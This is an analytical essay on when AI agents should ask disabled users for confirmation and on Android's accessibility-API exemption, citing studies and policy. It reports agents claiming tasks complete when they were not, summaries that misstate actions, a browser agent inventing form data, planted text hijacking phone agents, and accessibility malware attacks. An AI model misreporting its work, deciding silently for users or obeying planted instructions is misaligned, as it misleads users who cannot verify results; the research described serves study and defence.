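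The resolution states that many blind, low-vision and deafblind customers find the process difficult or impossible, especially on the same device they are using for the call. A blind caller with one phone has to leave the call screen, find the message, open the link and search an unfamiliar page for the button. Her screen reader speaks every step aloud while an Amazon employee is talking to her through the same phone. If she misses something, she has to go back over it while the employee waits. A sighted caller can glance at the screen, and a caller with a second device can keep the two voices apart.

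W3C's note had described the same conflict years earlier. Webex, a conference-calling service, had callers press 1 to join a meeting. A blind smartphone user had to find the keypad by listening to her screen reader while Webex kept repeating the instruction over it.

The council lists four other methods that Amazon could offer: a one-time code, approval in Amazon's app, email verification and telephone verification. It argues that Amazon could provide several of them without harming security. That is plausible, since companies already use all four, but they aren't equally safe. For instance, a thief who has taken over a customer's email account could pass an email check, so Amazon might reasonably refuse to rely on that alone for an expensive order.

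No single method on the list would suit everyone, which is why the resolution calls for several methods rather than one better one. A caller could read out a one-time code without having to find a button, but she would still have to find the message during the call. Approval in the app depends on how well the app works. Telephone verification is useless to a customer who can't hear.

The complaint is based on reports from the council's members and does not count how many callers failed. According to the complaint, which includes a request for a meeting by February 1, 2027, about a year of talks with Amazon had produced no solutions. The case also weakens the defence that a customer without her agent can still order by phone, because here the phone line sent callers back to a web page.

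### How a website could find out

The disagreement about CAPTCHAs is partly about values, but much of it is about how much fraud the test prevents and how many real customers it locks out. A large shop could measure both, but no company appears to have published both figures for the same site with and without the test.

A shop could show the test to a random half of its visitors, then compare the two halves for stolen accounts, disputed payments, bulk purchases and genuine customers who gave up. But criminals might notice the unprotected half and concentrate on it, which would make the test look more useful than it is. Switching the test on and off for the whole site in alternate months would avoid that. The shop should also try alternatives, such as a limit on login attempts, because a CAPTCHA that prevents a lot of fraud compared with no protection may prevent very little more than a sensible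 limit would.

The results could favour either side. If, for every 100,000 logins, the test prevented 500 thefts and locked out five customers, the shop would have good reason to keep it and give those five another way to log in. It would have little reason to keep the test if those numbers were reversed.

The shop would have to count disabled customers separately, because an overall average would hide the test's effect on them. If 1% of customers used screen readers and the test stopped all of them, the share of customers who completed their orders would fall by about one percentage point, which a manager could easily blame on a slow week. The shop could avoid questioning every customer by recruiting volunteers who use screen readers, braille displays, switches or agents.

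## Whether a confirmation protects a user who cannot easily check the screen

When an agent asks a blind customer to approve her $78.40 grocery order, the confirmation protects her only if she has some way to notice that the order is wrong. Otherwise, she will approve correct and incorrect orders alike, and the confirmation will only waste her time.

A short test makes this more precise. A pause is worth having when

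p × d × L > c

- p is the chance that the action is wrong.
- d is the chance that this user catches the mistake at this prompt.
- L is the loss if the mistake goes through.
- c is the cost of the pause to this user.

The left side is the average loss that the pause prevents. Developers' safety reports mostly cover how often agents go wrong (p) and how much harm results (L). A disability can reverse the answer without changing either of these, because it changes d and c.

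### Four users at the same prompt

Suppose an agent gets 2% of grocery orders wrong, and a wrong order takes an hour to fix. The table gives everything in seconds of the user's time. The numbers are invented and only show how the test works.

| User and prompt (invented numbers) | Chance of catching a mistake (d) | Time the pause saves on average (p × d × L) | Time the pause costs (c) | Worth having? |
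|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted mouse user who can see the basket | 50% | 36 s | 5 s | Yes |
| Screen reader user who hears only "Approve?" | 5% | 3.6 s | 15 s | No |
| The same user, who hears the items, total and address | 50% | 36 s | 25 s | Yes |
| Switch user who can see the basket | 50% | 36 s | 45 s | No |

The screen reader user faces the same risk in both of her rows. The longer prompt takes her ten more seconds but makes her ten times as likely to catch a mistake.

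The switch user can check the basket as well as anyone, but she has to wait for the highlight to reach the button. The "No" in her row depends on her correcting a wrong order in an hour, and she would be slow at that too. If it took her three hours, the pause would save her 108 seconds on average, well over the 45 it takes.

If a newer model got only 0.5% of orders wrong, every saving in the table would fall to a quarter of its current value, and only the sighted mouse user would still gain from the pause. So as agents improve, a confirmation can stop being worthwhile for disabled users while remaining worthwhile for everyone else. Higher stakes make confirmations more worthwhile. Even the bare "Approve?" is worthwhile once a mistake would lose the user more than about four hours, so a bad prompt before a large bank transfer may be better than none.

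The test treats each prompt separately, so it makes frequent prompting look better than it is. A needless prompt can add to approval fatigue and lower d at the next prompt.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models when an agent should ask for confirmation during a task with many steps. When people found that an agent had gone wrong, they usually went back through its steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Checking more often takes up more of the user's time but leaves fewer steps to search and redo after an error. The researchers' program works backwards from the last step to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time. In their example, an agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right, 90% for the third, and 85% for each of the last two. Once the user has approved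 step 1, the best schedule is to ask again after steps 2, 3 and 5.

In a trial with simulated agents, this schedule cut the time for a task by 13.5% compared with asking only at the end, and 39 of 48 people preferred it. The formula can use each person's checking times, so someone could fit it to a switch user. However, the researchers used averages and don't report testing it with disabled people. The formula also assumes that a user who looks at a step can always tell whether it is right, which amounts to setting d at 100%.

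### How often sighted people catch a mistake

People who can see the whole screen often miss mistakes too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In the hardest cases, the code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants fixed 27.8% of these hidden faults in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51.4% in the second. In 79% of the cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

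Seeing the checks fail helped people only briefly. They fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If shoppers behave similarly, they will be badly prepared for a wrong order after a long run of correct ones, whether or not they can see the screen.

Giving people more to read doesn't solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when the display listed an agent's steps with summaries in between. A blind user would also take longer to get through such a list, so it could raise c without improving d much.

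Supervision sometimes helps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites with manipulative designs, such as defaults that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped the task as soon as the agent behaved unexpectedly. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and the live page, and eight of them described switching back and forth and often missing actions. This would be even harder for a screen reader user, who can listen to the plan or the page but not both at once.

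### Tasks that only looked finished

The best evidence on what blind users miss comes from Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*. Before building the agent of that name, they had four blind or low-vision people use a simpler agent, based on the open-source TaxyAI and running on GPT-4 by default, for a week of everyday web tasks. The participants made 576 feasible requests, and the agent reported completing 484 of them. Two researchers then reviewed the records to see what had happened.

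| What had happened in the 484 "complete" tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent had done what the user asked | 189 |
| The agent had failed to do it | 113 |
| The user had left something out, such as a travel date, and the agent hadn't asked | 107 |
| Several options fitted the request, and the agent had picked one | 75 |

Only 39% of the tasks were actually complete. In 182 others, the agent had made a choice that the user should have made. One participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and the agent chose one of several at the same price without mentioning that the others had different flavours or better ratings.

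Follow-up interviews showed that participants hadn't known they had a choice in 95% of the ambiguous cases. "Without this interview I wouldn't know there were several choices at the same price," one said. The interviews covered selected tasks from only four people, so the 95% is rough. If it is close to right, a bare "Approve?" at the end of each task would have been almost useless for this kind of problem. About 38 of every 100 "complete" tasks contained an undisclosed choice, and the user would have known about it in roughly two of them.

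The researchers had already instructed the agent not to complete high-risk steps such as checkout. That safeguard couldn't help here, because choosing a flavour wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

The participants liked the agent anyway. On the tasks they discussed in the interviews, they succeeded 40% of the time with the agent and 25% with a screen reader alone, and they took 42 seconds with the agent instead of 217. A user who gives up the agent because it hides choices from her goes back to a slower and less reliable method.

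Perplexity's Comet browser, a newer product, behaved similarly. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (Colazzo and Anzillotti, 2026) describes a low-vision computer engineer using its voice mode in May 2026. On a public administration website, Comet filled in a form with made-up data without asking him. On a shopping site, it didn't tell him about one of a product's options and chose for him. When it took a long time to respond, it made no sound, and he knew it was still working only because he could make out a coloured animation around the page. This was a single session with one expert, who remained optimistic about the technology. But a fully blind user couldn't have seen the animation, and someone who can't see a form has little chance of noticing an invented answer in it.

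### How Morae decides when to ask

Morae tries to ask only when the user has something to decide. At each step it works through this procedure:

1. It divides its planned actions into critical ones, which reveal information a choice depends on, and the rest. If critical actions remain, it does them first.
2. It asks itself whether the request is ambiguous, for instance because several products fit or because the user left out a detail. It can answer yes or no, or decide that a question is unimportant or unanswerable and carry on.
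3. If any answer is yes, it checks whether it has collected enough detail for the user to choose well. If it hasn't, it collects more. If it has, it pauses.
4. If no answer is yes, it continues with the task.

For the sparkling water, Morae sorts the results by price, finds three drinks tied for cheapest, and notes their flavours and ratings. It then plays a tone and offers the three in a small form that works with a screen reader. If it had asked at the start, it could only have said that there might be several drinks.

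In terms of the test, Morae raises d by giving the user the facts she was missing. It largely ignores L, because it checks for choices in the same way whether the user is picking a drink or a mortgage. Peng and colleagues suggest replacing its yes-or-no rule for pausing with a score, so that the agent would pause more readily when making a payment than when scrolling.

Researchers tested the rule on 256 tasks, running each one three times. Half of the tasks needed a pause, and an agent succeeded on those only if it stopped at exactly the step where the researchers thought it should. On the other half, it had to finish without stopping.

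| Agent | Success where a pause was needed | Success where none was | Share of its pauses that were right | Share of needed pauses it made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to pause when the user's choice was unclear | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Looks for ambiguity at every step, without Morae's planning | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

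Morae did better than Operator on tasks where the user had a decision to make, but worse on the others. Overall, Morae scored 55.2% and Operator 53.1%, but the test was split evenly between the two kinds of task, and Morae leads only if more than about 42% of tasks need a pause. In the field study, 38% of the tasks reported complete needed a pause, and on that mix Operator would have led by about one percentage point.

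Counting every failure equally is also misleading. An unnecessary question takes the user a few seconds to answer, but a missed one can leave her with something she doesn't want, unaware that she had other options. Morae's advantage is that it misses fewer of these questions. It still missed three in ten of the pauses it should have made, and four in ten of the pauses it did make were unnecessary or too early.

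Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and the newer version of TaxyAI on Target's shopping site, Google Calendar and Google Docs. Each did nine tasks with every agent.

| Average per participant | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 56 s | 87 s | 129 s |
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the participant's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

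All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it was the slowest. If the times include failed attempts, Morae took about 212 seconds per completed task, only slightly longer than Operator's roughly 200.

The pauses don't explain all of the difference. Operator showed its work as a picture streamed from a remote computer, which a screen reader couldn't read, while Morae worked in the user's own browser and played sounds as it clicked and typed. The researchers were also testing their own design, on tasks from their own test set. But participants singled out the choices in their comments. One said that Morae "clearly described all available choices and allowed me to decide independently".

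Morae and TaxyAI ran on GPT-4o, and much stronger models have followed. Those models should make fewer plain errors, such as failing to sort by price, but a user still has to tell them which flavour she wants.

### Mistakes that sound like success

The diary study by Kodandaram and colleagues shows what other mistakes a confirmation has to catch. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of blind users' commands in the study. When the researchers later ran the same commands through four other models, Claude Sonnet completed 48.5%, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use 43.9%, UI-TARS 39.8% and Qwen3-VL 37.9%.

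GPT-5 partly completed another 431 of the 1,258 commands, getting through an average of 68% of the necessary steps before it went wrong. These half-finished tasks are hard to catch by ear. In about a fifth of them, the agent lost track of part of the user's request. Asked to set the font to Arial and the size to 14, for example, an agent sometimes changed the font but left the size unchanged. If it then asked "I've changed the font to Arial, is that right?", a blind user could truthfully say yes, while a sighted user would have a fair chance of noticing that the text was still small.

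A confirmation also can't help when an agent wrongly decides to do nothing. In one case, the agent reported that Word had no option for custom margins, although it did. There was no action for the user to approve, and she would have had to know Word's menus to realise the agent was mistaken.

Besides keeping the agent away from banking and passwords, some participants gave up on whole types of task after repeated failures. After trouble with formatting in Word, some avoided similar edits in OneNote. The 52.5% therefore describes only the tasks people were willing to try. Avoiding a task protects users from the agent's mistakes but also leaves them without its help.

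### Why watching the agent is a poor substitute

A sighted user can watch an agent work and step in, so she depends less on the final confirmation. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues limited an agent to the keyboard in their A11y-CUA tests, and its success rate fell sharply. They also tested a magnified screen and a second model.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard and mouse, full screen | 78.3% | 20.0% |
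| Keyboard only, with a screen reader running | 41.7% | 0% |
| Screen magnified to 150% | 28.3% | 0% |

Claude's average time also doubled, from 325 seconds to 651, when it had only the keyboard, and rose to 1,072 seconds with the magnifier. Real use is harder than these tests, since the keyboard-only agent could still see the whole screen. So slowing an agent down to let a blind user follow each step would have made it far less likely to finish the job. The tests used 2025 models, and stronger ones have followed, so the gap may have narrowed.

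Delegation also takes away the blind participants' habits of repeating an action to make sure it had worked and listening for messages such as "Saved" or "Added to cart". In all three conditions, the agents often stopped just before the last step, without pressing "Save" or "Apply". A user who hears that her document is ready may find out only later that the agent never saved it.

Newer results are patchy. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) reports a September 2026 study of 1,560 attempts by agents on six websites, run by AudioEye, which sells accessibility services. On the site with the most accessibility problems, agents completed 31% of tasks before repairs and 96% afterwards. AudioEye has an interest in that result, but the change is large and suggests that the same agent can need close supervision on one site and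 very little on another. The article also mentions an experiment in which 30 blind and low-vision people did better with a conversational browsing prototype than with screen readers. It lists independent evaluations with disabled users among the things still missing. Nobody appears to have repeated the diary study or the A11y-CUA tests with the leading models of late 2026.

### Checking against something other than the agent

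The spoken summary in the table at the start helps only if it is accurate. Zhou and colleagues found that the most common error in their first study was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. While booking a trip, for example, the agent listed "click July 4th" as its action, but the screenshot showed July 9th. A sighted user can compare the two. A blind user who hears "July 4th" will approve the booking, and a longer, friendlier summary would make her more confident. To protect her, the summary has to be drawn from the page rather than the agent's plan.

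In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey on AI that describes pictures and reads print, Hanuschock and Silverman found that 21% of blind and low-vision users said a mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. The responses also give some idea of how people catch errors. One respondent had used AI to read tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader. The AI "provided some very incorrect information", and the respondent avoided serious filing mistakes only by checking with a person. Another asked for the directions on a tube of ointment, heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day", and now intends to always confirm such things with a human.

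In the tax case someone had a second source of information, and in the ointment case the error was absurd. If the AI had said "apply four times a day" when the label said twice, the instruction wouldn't have sounded wrong. An "Is this right?" prompt wouldn't have helped in either case, because the user would have had only the AI's own answer to check against.

The difficulty of catching errors explains only part of the gap between 21% and 9%. Blind and low-vision users were also far more likely to use these tools every day (51% against 9%), so they had more chances to be harmed, and some used them on riskier material, such as medical and financial papers. The survey found a similar gap for AI captions, which had harmed 24% of deaf and hard-of-hearing users and 4% of nondisabled users.

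Asking a person to check the screen can also expose private information. Among everyone who used AI descriptions, 60% would rather have AI than a human reader for sensitive papers, provided that the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled users would still prefer the AI if it sent the images to a technology company. So a blind customer who wants to check a bank transfer may have to show her account to a neighbour or a company, and she may not want to do either. In Morae, a second AI model looks at the finished page on request. She can then rely less on the first model's report, although both models could misread the same page.

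Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment* that agents need different rules for blind users because developers assume that users can easily check results and fix mistakes. They draw on 778 examples of assistance from 417 publications. Many of these concern walking safely or reading labels, where a wrong answer can injure someone, so the argument applies only partly to groceries. But they are right that L varies with the user. A sighted customer who receives the wrong box of tablets can see the mistake when she opens the parcel, while a blind customer may rely on another AI description to discover it.

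### Confirming by voice

*Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean study in which 12 people who were blind or nearly so shopped on Naver, a Korean website. The participants spoke their requests, and a researcher typed them into OpenAI's Operator to avoid speech recognition errors.

The participants could handle about three products at a time. They wanted the name, price and rating first, and other details only if they asked. Unlike someone reading a page, a listener can't glance back at the first product after reaching the third, which limits how much a spoken confirmation can usefully contain. A prompt that lists 25 groceries with their weights and ingredients gives the user everything she needs, but she may have forgotten the first item by the end.

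They also repeatedly asked the agent to double-check before it put something in the basket. A shopper who can't see the basket may not know that the wrong item is there, and can't undo a mistake without finding out about it. That is a reason to confirm this step, even though it is a poor place for a confirmation by the usual standards because items can be taken out again.

Shin and colleagues recommend phrasing these checks as statements instead of questions. The agent would say "I'm adding two cartons of oat milk at $3.50 each" and carry on unless the customer objected. This reduces c in the test almost to zero, because she has to respond only when something is wrong. But she may also be silent because she didn't hear or has gone to answer the door, which is a tolerable risk when buying oat milk but not when making a bank transfer.

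The study left out payment and took place in a laboratory with a stable connection. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that every participant had lost their sight after birth, so people who have never seen colours or patterns might want different information.

Where a prompt appears matters as well as how it is worded. In *From Struggle to Success*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consulted three experienced screen reader users while designing AskEase, an assistant that explains how to do a task instead of doing it. The users said that switching to a separate help window interrupted their work and that finding their place again took effort. A confirmation that opens in a side panel could interrupt a user in the same way, and c would then include the time she spends finding her place again.

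### Motor, cognitive and speech disabilities

Most of this evidence comes from blind and low-vision people, and hardly any of it applies to people with other disabilities. The switch user's row in the table is plausible, but no published study appears to have measured how long switch users take to answer an agent's prompts or how many mistakes they catch. A researcher could fairly easily time switch users answering real prompts and put the results into Zhou and colleagues' formula.

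For someone with a cognitive disability, d depends on whether she understands the question, remembers what she asked for, and feels able to refuse. Reading out the items, total and address gives the blind customer the information she was missing, but it could overwhelm a person who has trouble holding several facts in mind. Peng and colleagues leave people with cognitive disabilities and people with motor impairments to future work. They suggest simpler text for the first group and adjustable controls for the second, but no trial has tested either idea yet.

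There is even less evidence on speech disabilities. The American Foundation for the Blind's survey reached only 27 people who used a device or app to communicate, and it asked them about the quality of its voice, not about agents. One respondent complained that AI captions are "horrible" at transcribing the speech of some of these devices. If an agent made the same errors, it might miss a spoken "no". An agent that goes ahead unless the customer objects would then be dangerous for her, because it could place an order she had refused.

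### Which pauses blind users want

Blind users in these studies wanted agents to consult them more about choices. All ten participants in the Morae trial preferred the agent that asked more questions. People who aren't blind have made the same complaint. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Operator asked before placing an order but frustrated participants by choosing among several valid options on its own. One participant wanted to hear the top three choices before confirming.

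Blind participants in the diary study also wanted the agent to check with them before it deleted content, changed settings or handled sensitive information. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important," one said. "I do not want it making decisions on its own."

There is less evidence on whether blind people want fewer pauses elsewhere, but it suggests that they do. A participant in Morae's field study was pleased that the agent "automates repetitive operations and lets me decide what I want". Peng and colleagues concluded from their trial that some steps call for an immediate stop, while routine ones can go ahead without interruption. One person in that trial was comfortable letting the agent proceed alone but thought others might want more frequent pauses, and asked for a setting to control this. Another wanted the agent to report how confident it was so that she could decide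 when to look more closely herself. No study has yet given blind people the permission prompts used in current products and recorded which ones they would remove.

Under these preferences, the agent handling the $78.40 order would ask the customer about the missing oat milk and give the ingredients of both replacements. Before payment, she would hear the items that had changed since last week, the total and the delivery address, all taken from the shop's own page. The agent wouldn't interrupt her to ask whether it may scroll down.

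## Whether an exemption for assistive technology can be kept from attackers

An agent that can order groceries in a browser may not be able to do so in the shop's Android app. A phone agent usually needs Android's accessibility interface to read and press buttons in another company's app. The security study *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) describes this interface as the core infrastructure of modern phone agents. Google restricts it because criminals use it to empty bank accounts, but exempts tools made for disabled people. The exemption is useful only if disabled people can benefit from it without thieves being able to exploit it.

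### Why a screen reader needs the powers that malware wants

Android normally isolates apps from one another, so a game can't read a bank balance or press a button in a messaging app. This rule would also stop a screen reader from reading other apps, so Android makes an exception for accessibility services, as Xu, Yao and colleagues explain in *DVa* (2024). Once the phone's owner switches on an accessibility service, Android notifies it when something changes on the screen, gives it the text and layout of the window, and lets it press, scroll and type.

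A switch user's software needs access to whatever app she opens so that it can highlight and press the buttons. Malware with the same access can read her bank balance, open the transfer page and press "Send".

The interface also weakens a common safeguard. Operating systems ask the user to approve dangerous changes by pressing a button, and treat the press as proof that a person agreed. But software that can press any button for a disabled user can press that one too, as Jang, Song and colleagues pointed out in *A11y Attacks* (2014).

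Limiting assistive technology's access is difficult. In *A11y and Privacy don't have to be mutually exclusive*, Huang, Backes and Bugiel compared 55 malicious apps, 35 utilities such as password managers, and five apps made for disabled people. The apps for disabled people contained eight accessibility services, all of which monitored every app on the phone, compared with 86% of the services in the malware and 67% of those in the utilities. Five apps is a small sample, but the result makes sense because a screen reader's developer can't know which apps a blind person will open, whereas a thief may need to monitor only a few. If Google treated broad access as suspicious, it would flag genuine assistive tools more often than malware.

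Huang and colleagues instead suggest controlling where the information goes. Their design splits an accessibility app into small modules and limits what each one can receive and pass on. One module of a screen reader could read the text on the screen and send it to the phone's speaker, but not to the internet. They adapted two real apps to work this way. The design suits agents less well, because many agents send the contents of the screen to a remote model, as a spying app would. An agent whose model runs on the phone would fit it better.

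### From academic warnings to banking malware

Jang and colleagues tested accessibility features on Windows, Ubuntu Linux, iOS and Android, and described 12 attacks that got past the systems' defences. They recommended that the assistive technology verify that a command comes from the user, that the operating system limit which programs the technology can control, and that each app be able to set its own limits.

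Voice control for someone with a motor disability has to be able to operate everything, so the only safeguard left is the tool's own check that a command comes from its user. An AI agent does this check poorly because it can mistake a stranger's text for its user's command.

The best-known warning is *Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017), which studied apps that had both accessibility access and permission to draw over other apps. If an attacker had only one of these permissions, the user would probably notice something odd, but an attacker with both could control what the user saw as well as what the phone did.

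The researchers had 20 people try an app of this kind and then log in to Facebook with a test account. The app stole the password and silently installed a second app with every permission enabled. None of the 20 suspected anything, and none could point to anything unusual even after being told the app was malicious. The researchers also easily got a demonstration app that requested both permissions into Google's store.

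Few of the apps using the interface were for disabled people. Among 4,455 leading Android apps, Fratantonio and colleagues found 24 that used it, none of them designed purely for people with disabilities. In *Kindness is a Risky Business* (2019), Diao, Zhang and colleagues scanned 91,605 apps from Google's store and found 337 that used it. Only 11 of those mentioned disabled users when explaining why they used it. The most common purposes were reading notifications and shutting down background apps to save battery.

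Diao and colleagues call every other use "misuse", which is too harsh a word for a password manager that saves a switch user from typing. Still, the count is encouraging for designing an exemption, because it suggests that reviewers would have few genuine tools to examine.

Criminals used the interface on a much larger scale. Xu and colleagues analysed 9,850 malware samples from August to December 2022, all of which requested accessibility access. Of these, 4,291 targeted particular apps, 215 apps in all. Banking apps were the most common target, with 3,579 samples, followed by cryptocurrency apps with 1,130. Many samples also used their access to stop the phone's owner from revoking it. Because these figures count malware variants, they indicate how much effort criminals put in but not how many victims there were or how much money was stolen.

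*Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) reports an internal Google analysis from 2022 that ranked abuse of accessibility features second among the techniques malware uses. Loading new code after installation ranked first, because it lets an app look harmless when a reviewer examines it.

They also warn that malware is more dangerous to people who already have accessibility services switched on, since the attacker doesn't have to persuade them to do so. Android asks for this permission separately for each app, so a new malicious app wouldn't automatically have it. But Diao and colleagues showed that an app with no sensitive permissions could exploit a legitimate app that had accessibility access. At least 11 alternative app stores used this access to press "Install" for their customers, and a malicious app could make the stores install a different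 app.

### Google's restrictions from 2017 to 2026

In November 2017, Google told developers to show that their apps used the accessibility interface to help disabled people or remove them from its store. CommonsWare's *AccessibilityServices, Play Store Bans, and API Design*, a developer's commentary, sympathised with the aim but pointed out a problem. Google had recently let apps respond to swipes on the fingerprint sensor, but had put this harmless feature inside the accessibility interface, so the new rule stopped ordinary apps from using the feature.

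Many developers objected, and Google suspended the threat the following month. In an email that Android Police published, the company said it was evaluating "responsible and innovative uses" of accessibility services.

Google tried again in 2021 with a declaration rule, described in XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*. Developers could declare an app to be an accessibility tool only if its main purpose was to support disabled people. Other apps could still use the interface, but their developers had to get Google's approval, tell users what data the app collected, and get their consent. By then Google offered other ways to build many of the features that had depended on accessibility access, so the rule disrupted honest developers less than the 2017 ban would have.

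Store rules don't stop criminals who distribute malware elsewhere. Google's *Launching enhanced fraud protection pilot in India* reported that over 95% of installations of major fraud malware came from sources such as browsers and messaging apps. Android 13, released in 2022, therefore made it harder for apps from these sources to get accessibility access. Android Authority's *Android 15 cracks down on sideloaded apps even harder to protect users* (2024) reported that Android 15 extended the restriction to other powers, such as reading text messages. The phone's owner can lift the restriction for each app in that app's settings.

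Google also began blocking some apps before they could be installed. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2024) announced the first trial in February 2024. Android's built-in malware scanner can block an app if someone tries to install it from a browser or messaging app and it requests one of a few sensitive permissions, including accessibility. Google reports that the scheme covered 185 markets by the end of 2025 and that year blocked 266 million installation attempts involving 872,000 different apps.

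The rule that matters most for agents, in effect since January 28, 2026, forbids apps in Google's store to use the accessibility interface to start, plan and carry out actions autonomously. In its *Preview* of the change, Google says such apps can change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge, and it describes the ban as a clarification of its existing rules. Developers may still offer automation that follows a fixed script written by a person, so a macro that reorders the same groceries is allowed, but an agent that chooses a substitute for an out-of-stock item isn't.

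The ban does little against thieves, who have no reason to obey a store's rules when they distribute apps outside it. It mainly affects honest developers, so Google can't justify it simply by pointing to the amount of banking malware. The ban can still be worthwhile, because an honest developer's agent can make a serious mistake.

The last restriction applies only to people who turn on Advanced Protection, a mode with stronger security. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps that misuse accessibility* reports that in a March 2026 test, Android refused accessibility access to dynamicSpot, an app that shows floating pop-ups, while the mode was on. In this mode, Android also takes access away from apps that already have it but aren't classed as accessibility tools.

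*Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026), an article by the security software company Malwarebytes, describes many banking trojans as "little more than accessibility API wrappers with criminal intent". According to the article, Google is betting that most users would rather be safe from theft than keep the convenience of a password manager that uses the API. That may be true of most users, but someone who needs an unverified tool to operate her phone would lose the use of the phone.

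### Three apps under the 2026 exemption

Google lets verified accessibility tools act autonomously if doing so serves their core purpose of helping disabled people. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* lists screen readers, braille systems, and switch and voice input as examples, and says that tools for people with cognitive disabilities can also qualify. A general voice assistant doesn't qualify, even if it helps people with motor disabilities in some situations.

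Suppose the maker of a verified screen reader adds an agent that can act for the user. Filling in a form with unlabelled fields clearly helps blind users with a difficulty caused by their disability. Buying cat food when the price drops is a less clear case, since sighted people would like that too. Google's wording ties the autonomous feature to the purpose of the app, so a sympathetic reviewer could allow both uses, but a strict one might allow only form-filling.

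The more serious problem is that a reviewer who confirms an app's purpose hasn't shown that it is safe, because an agent made for blind people can still be hijacked. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted text hijacked legitimate phone agents in 15% to 82% of trials, depending on the agent and its model. In its published questions for accessibility tools, Google asks about a core feature, the disabilities served and the intended users, and requests a video of the app in use. It doesn't ask how an agent would resist planted instructions, though it may test for this elsewhere in its review.

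An agent sold to the general public would probably not qualify for Google's exemption even if eight in ten of its users were blind, because Google requires disability support to be the app's primary purpose and expects the store description to make this obvious. If the company redesigned its marketing and user research around blind people, the agent might qualify with much the same code. A criminal could also write a convincing description, but he would still have to get a working app through the review.

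Google's best defence of this rule is that almost any agent helps some disabled people, so an exemption for all useful agents would leave almost nothing banned. The American rules on Segways avoid this problem because they depend on whether the individual needs the device, even though its maker designed it for everyone. But an app store would have to ask millions of people whether they need an agent, while a shop assistant can simply ask the customer about a Segway. Google's position also deserves some suspicion because the company makes its own agents and a strict rule hampers its competitors.

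The hardest case is a small developer's tool. Suppose a volunteer writes an app that lets a friend operate her phone with one switch, adds a simple agent, and puts it on his website. The store's ban doesn't apply there, but the malware scanner may block the installation because the app requests accessibility access. If the app does install, the friend has to open its settings page and lift Android's restriction before she can use it, and she may not be able to reach that page without the app.

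The table shows how the three apps would fare.

| | Screen reader with an agent, verified | General agent used mainly by blind people | Volunteer's switch app, unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it act autonomously through the accessibility interface? | Yes, for its core purpose | Not if it is in Google's store | The store's rule doesn't apply |
| Can the user install it and grant access? | Yes | Not for autonomous use, if it comes from the store | Perhaps, after lifting restrictions |
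| Does it keep its access under Advanced Protection? | Yes | No | No |

The volunteer could avoid most of these obstacles by getting verified, but he would have to prepare the declaration and video and pass the review. Google is also introducing identity checks for developers who distribute apps outside its store. It plans a lighter account that will let students and hobbyists share an app with a limited number of devices, which would be enough for a tool made for one friend but not if the tool became popular.

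A disabled person who is being targeted, such as a blind journalist or a switch user with an abusive former partner, has to choose between Advanced Protection and any unverified tool she relies on. Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android* says that the mode also blocks apps from unknown sources and updates to any such apps she already has.

### Windows and Apple

Windows has been more open. In 2014, Jang and colleagues found that a program needed no special permission to use its accessibility library. Microsoft does require an accessibility program to be digitally signed and installed in a protected folder before it can control windows that run with higher privileges. This openness has helped independent assistive technology. NVDA, a free screen reader from a small Australian charity, became one of the most widely used in the world without depending on an app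 store's approval. The agent that Kodandaram and colleagues tested with blind people also ran on Windows. But malware on the computer can also use much of the same interface without special permission.

Apple is far stricter on the iPhone. Jang and colleagues found no public accessibility library that would let an outside developer's app operate other apps, although a private framework provided most of the necessary functions. Apple provides the screen reader and switch control itself. Criminals therefore can't pose as the maker of a new screen reader and ask for access to everything, but a blind person who dislikes Apple's screen reader can't install another. The volunteer couldn't write his switch app for the iPhone. Macs are closer to Android, since the owner can give individual programs permission to control the computer.

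The 2014 study is too old to show which system is safest today, but the designs show that a company can avoid deciding who deserves an exemption by building all the assistive technology itself. Disabled people would then depend on that company to think of everything they need, and an agent from an outside developer would not have access.

### Banking apps that look for dangerous neighbours

A bank can't control what else is on a customer's phone, but its own app can take precautions. The crudest is to hide sensitive parts of the screen from every accessibility service, as in Huang and colleagues' example of a banking app that hides the box for an account number. This stops malware from reading the number, but it also blocks screen readers, so a blind customer can't check whom she is paying. If the app refused to run while any accessibility service was on, she couldn't use it with her screen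 reader at all.

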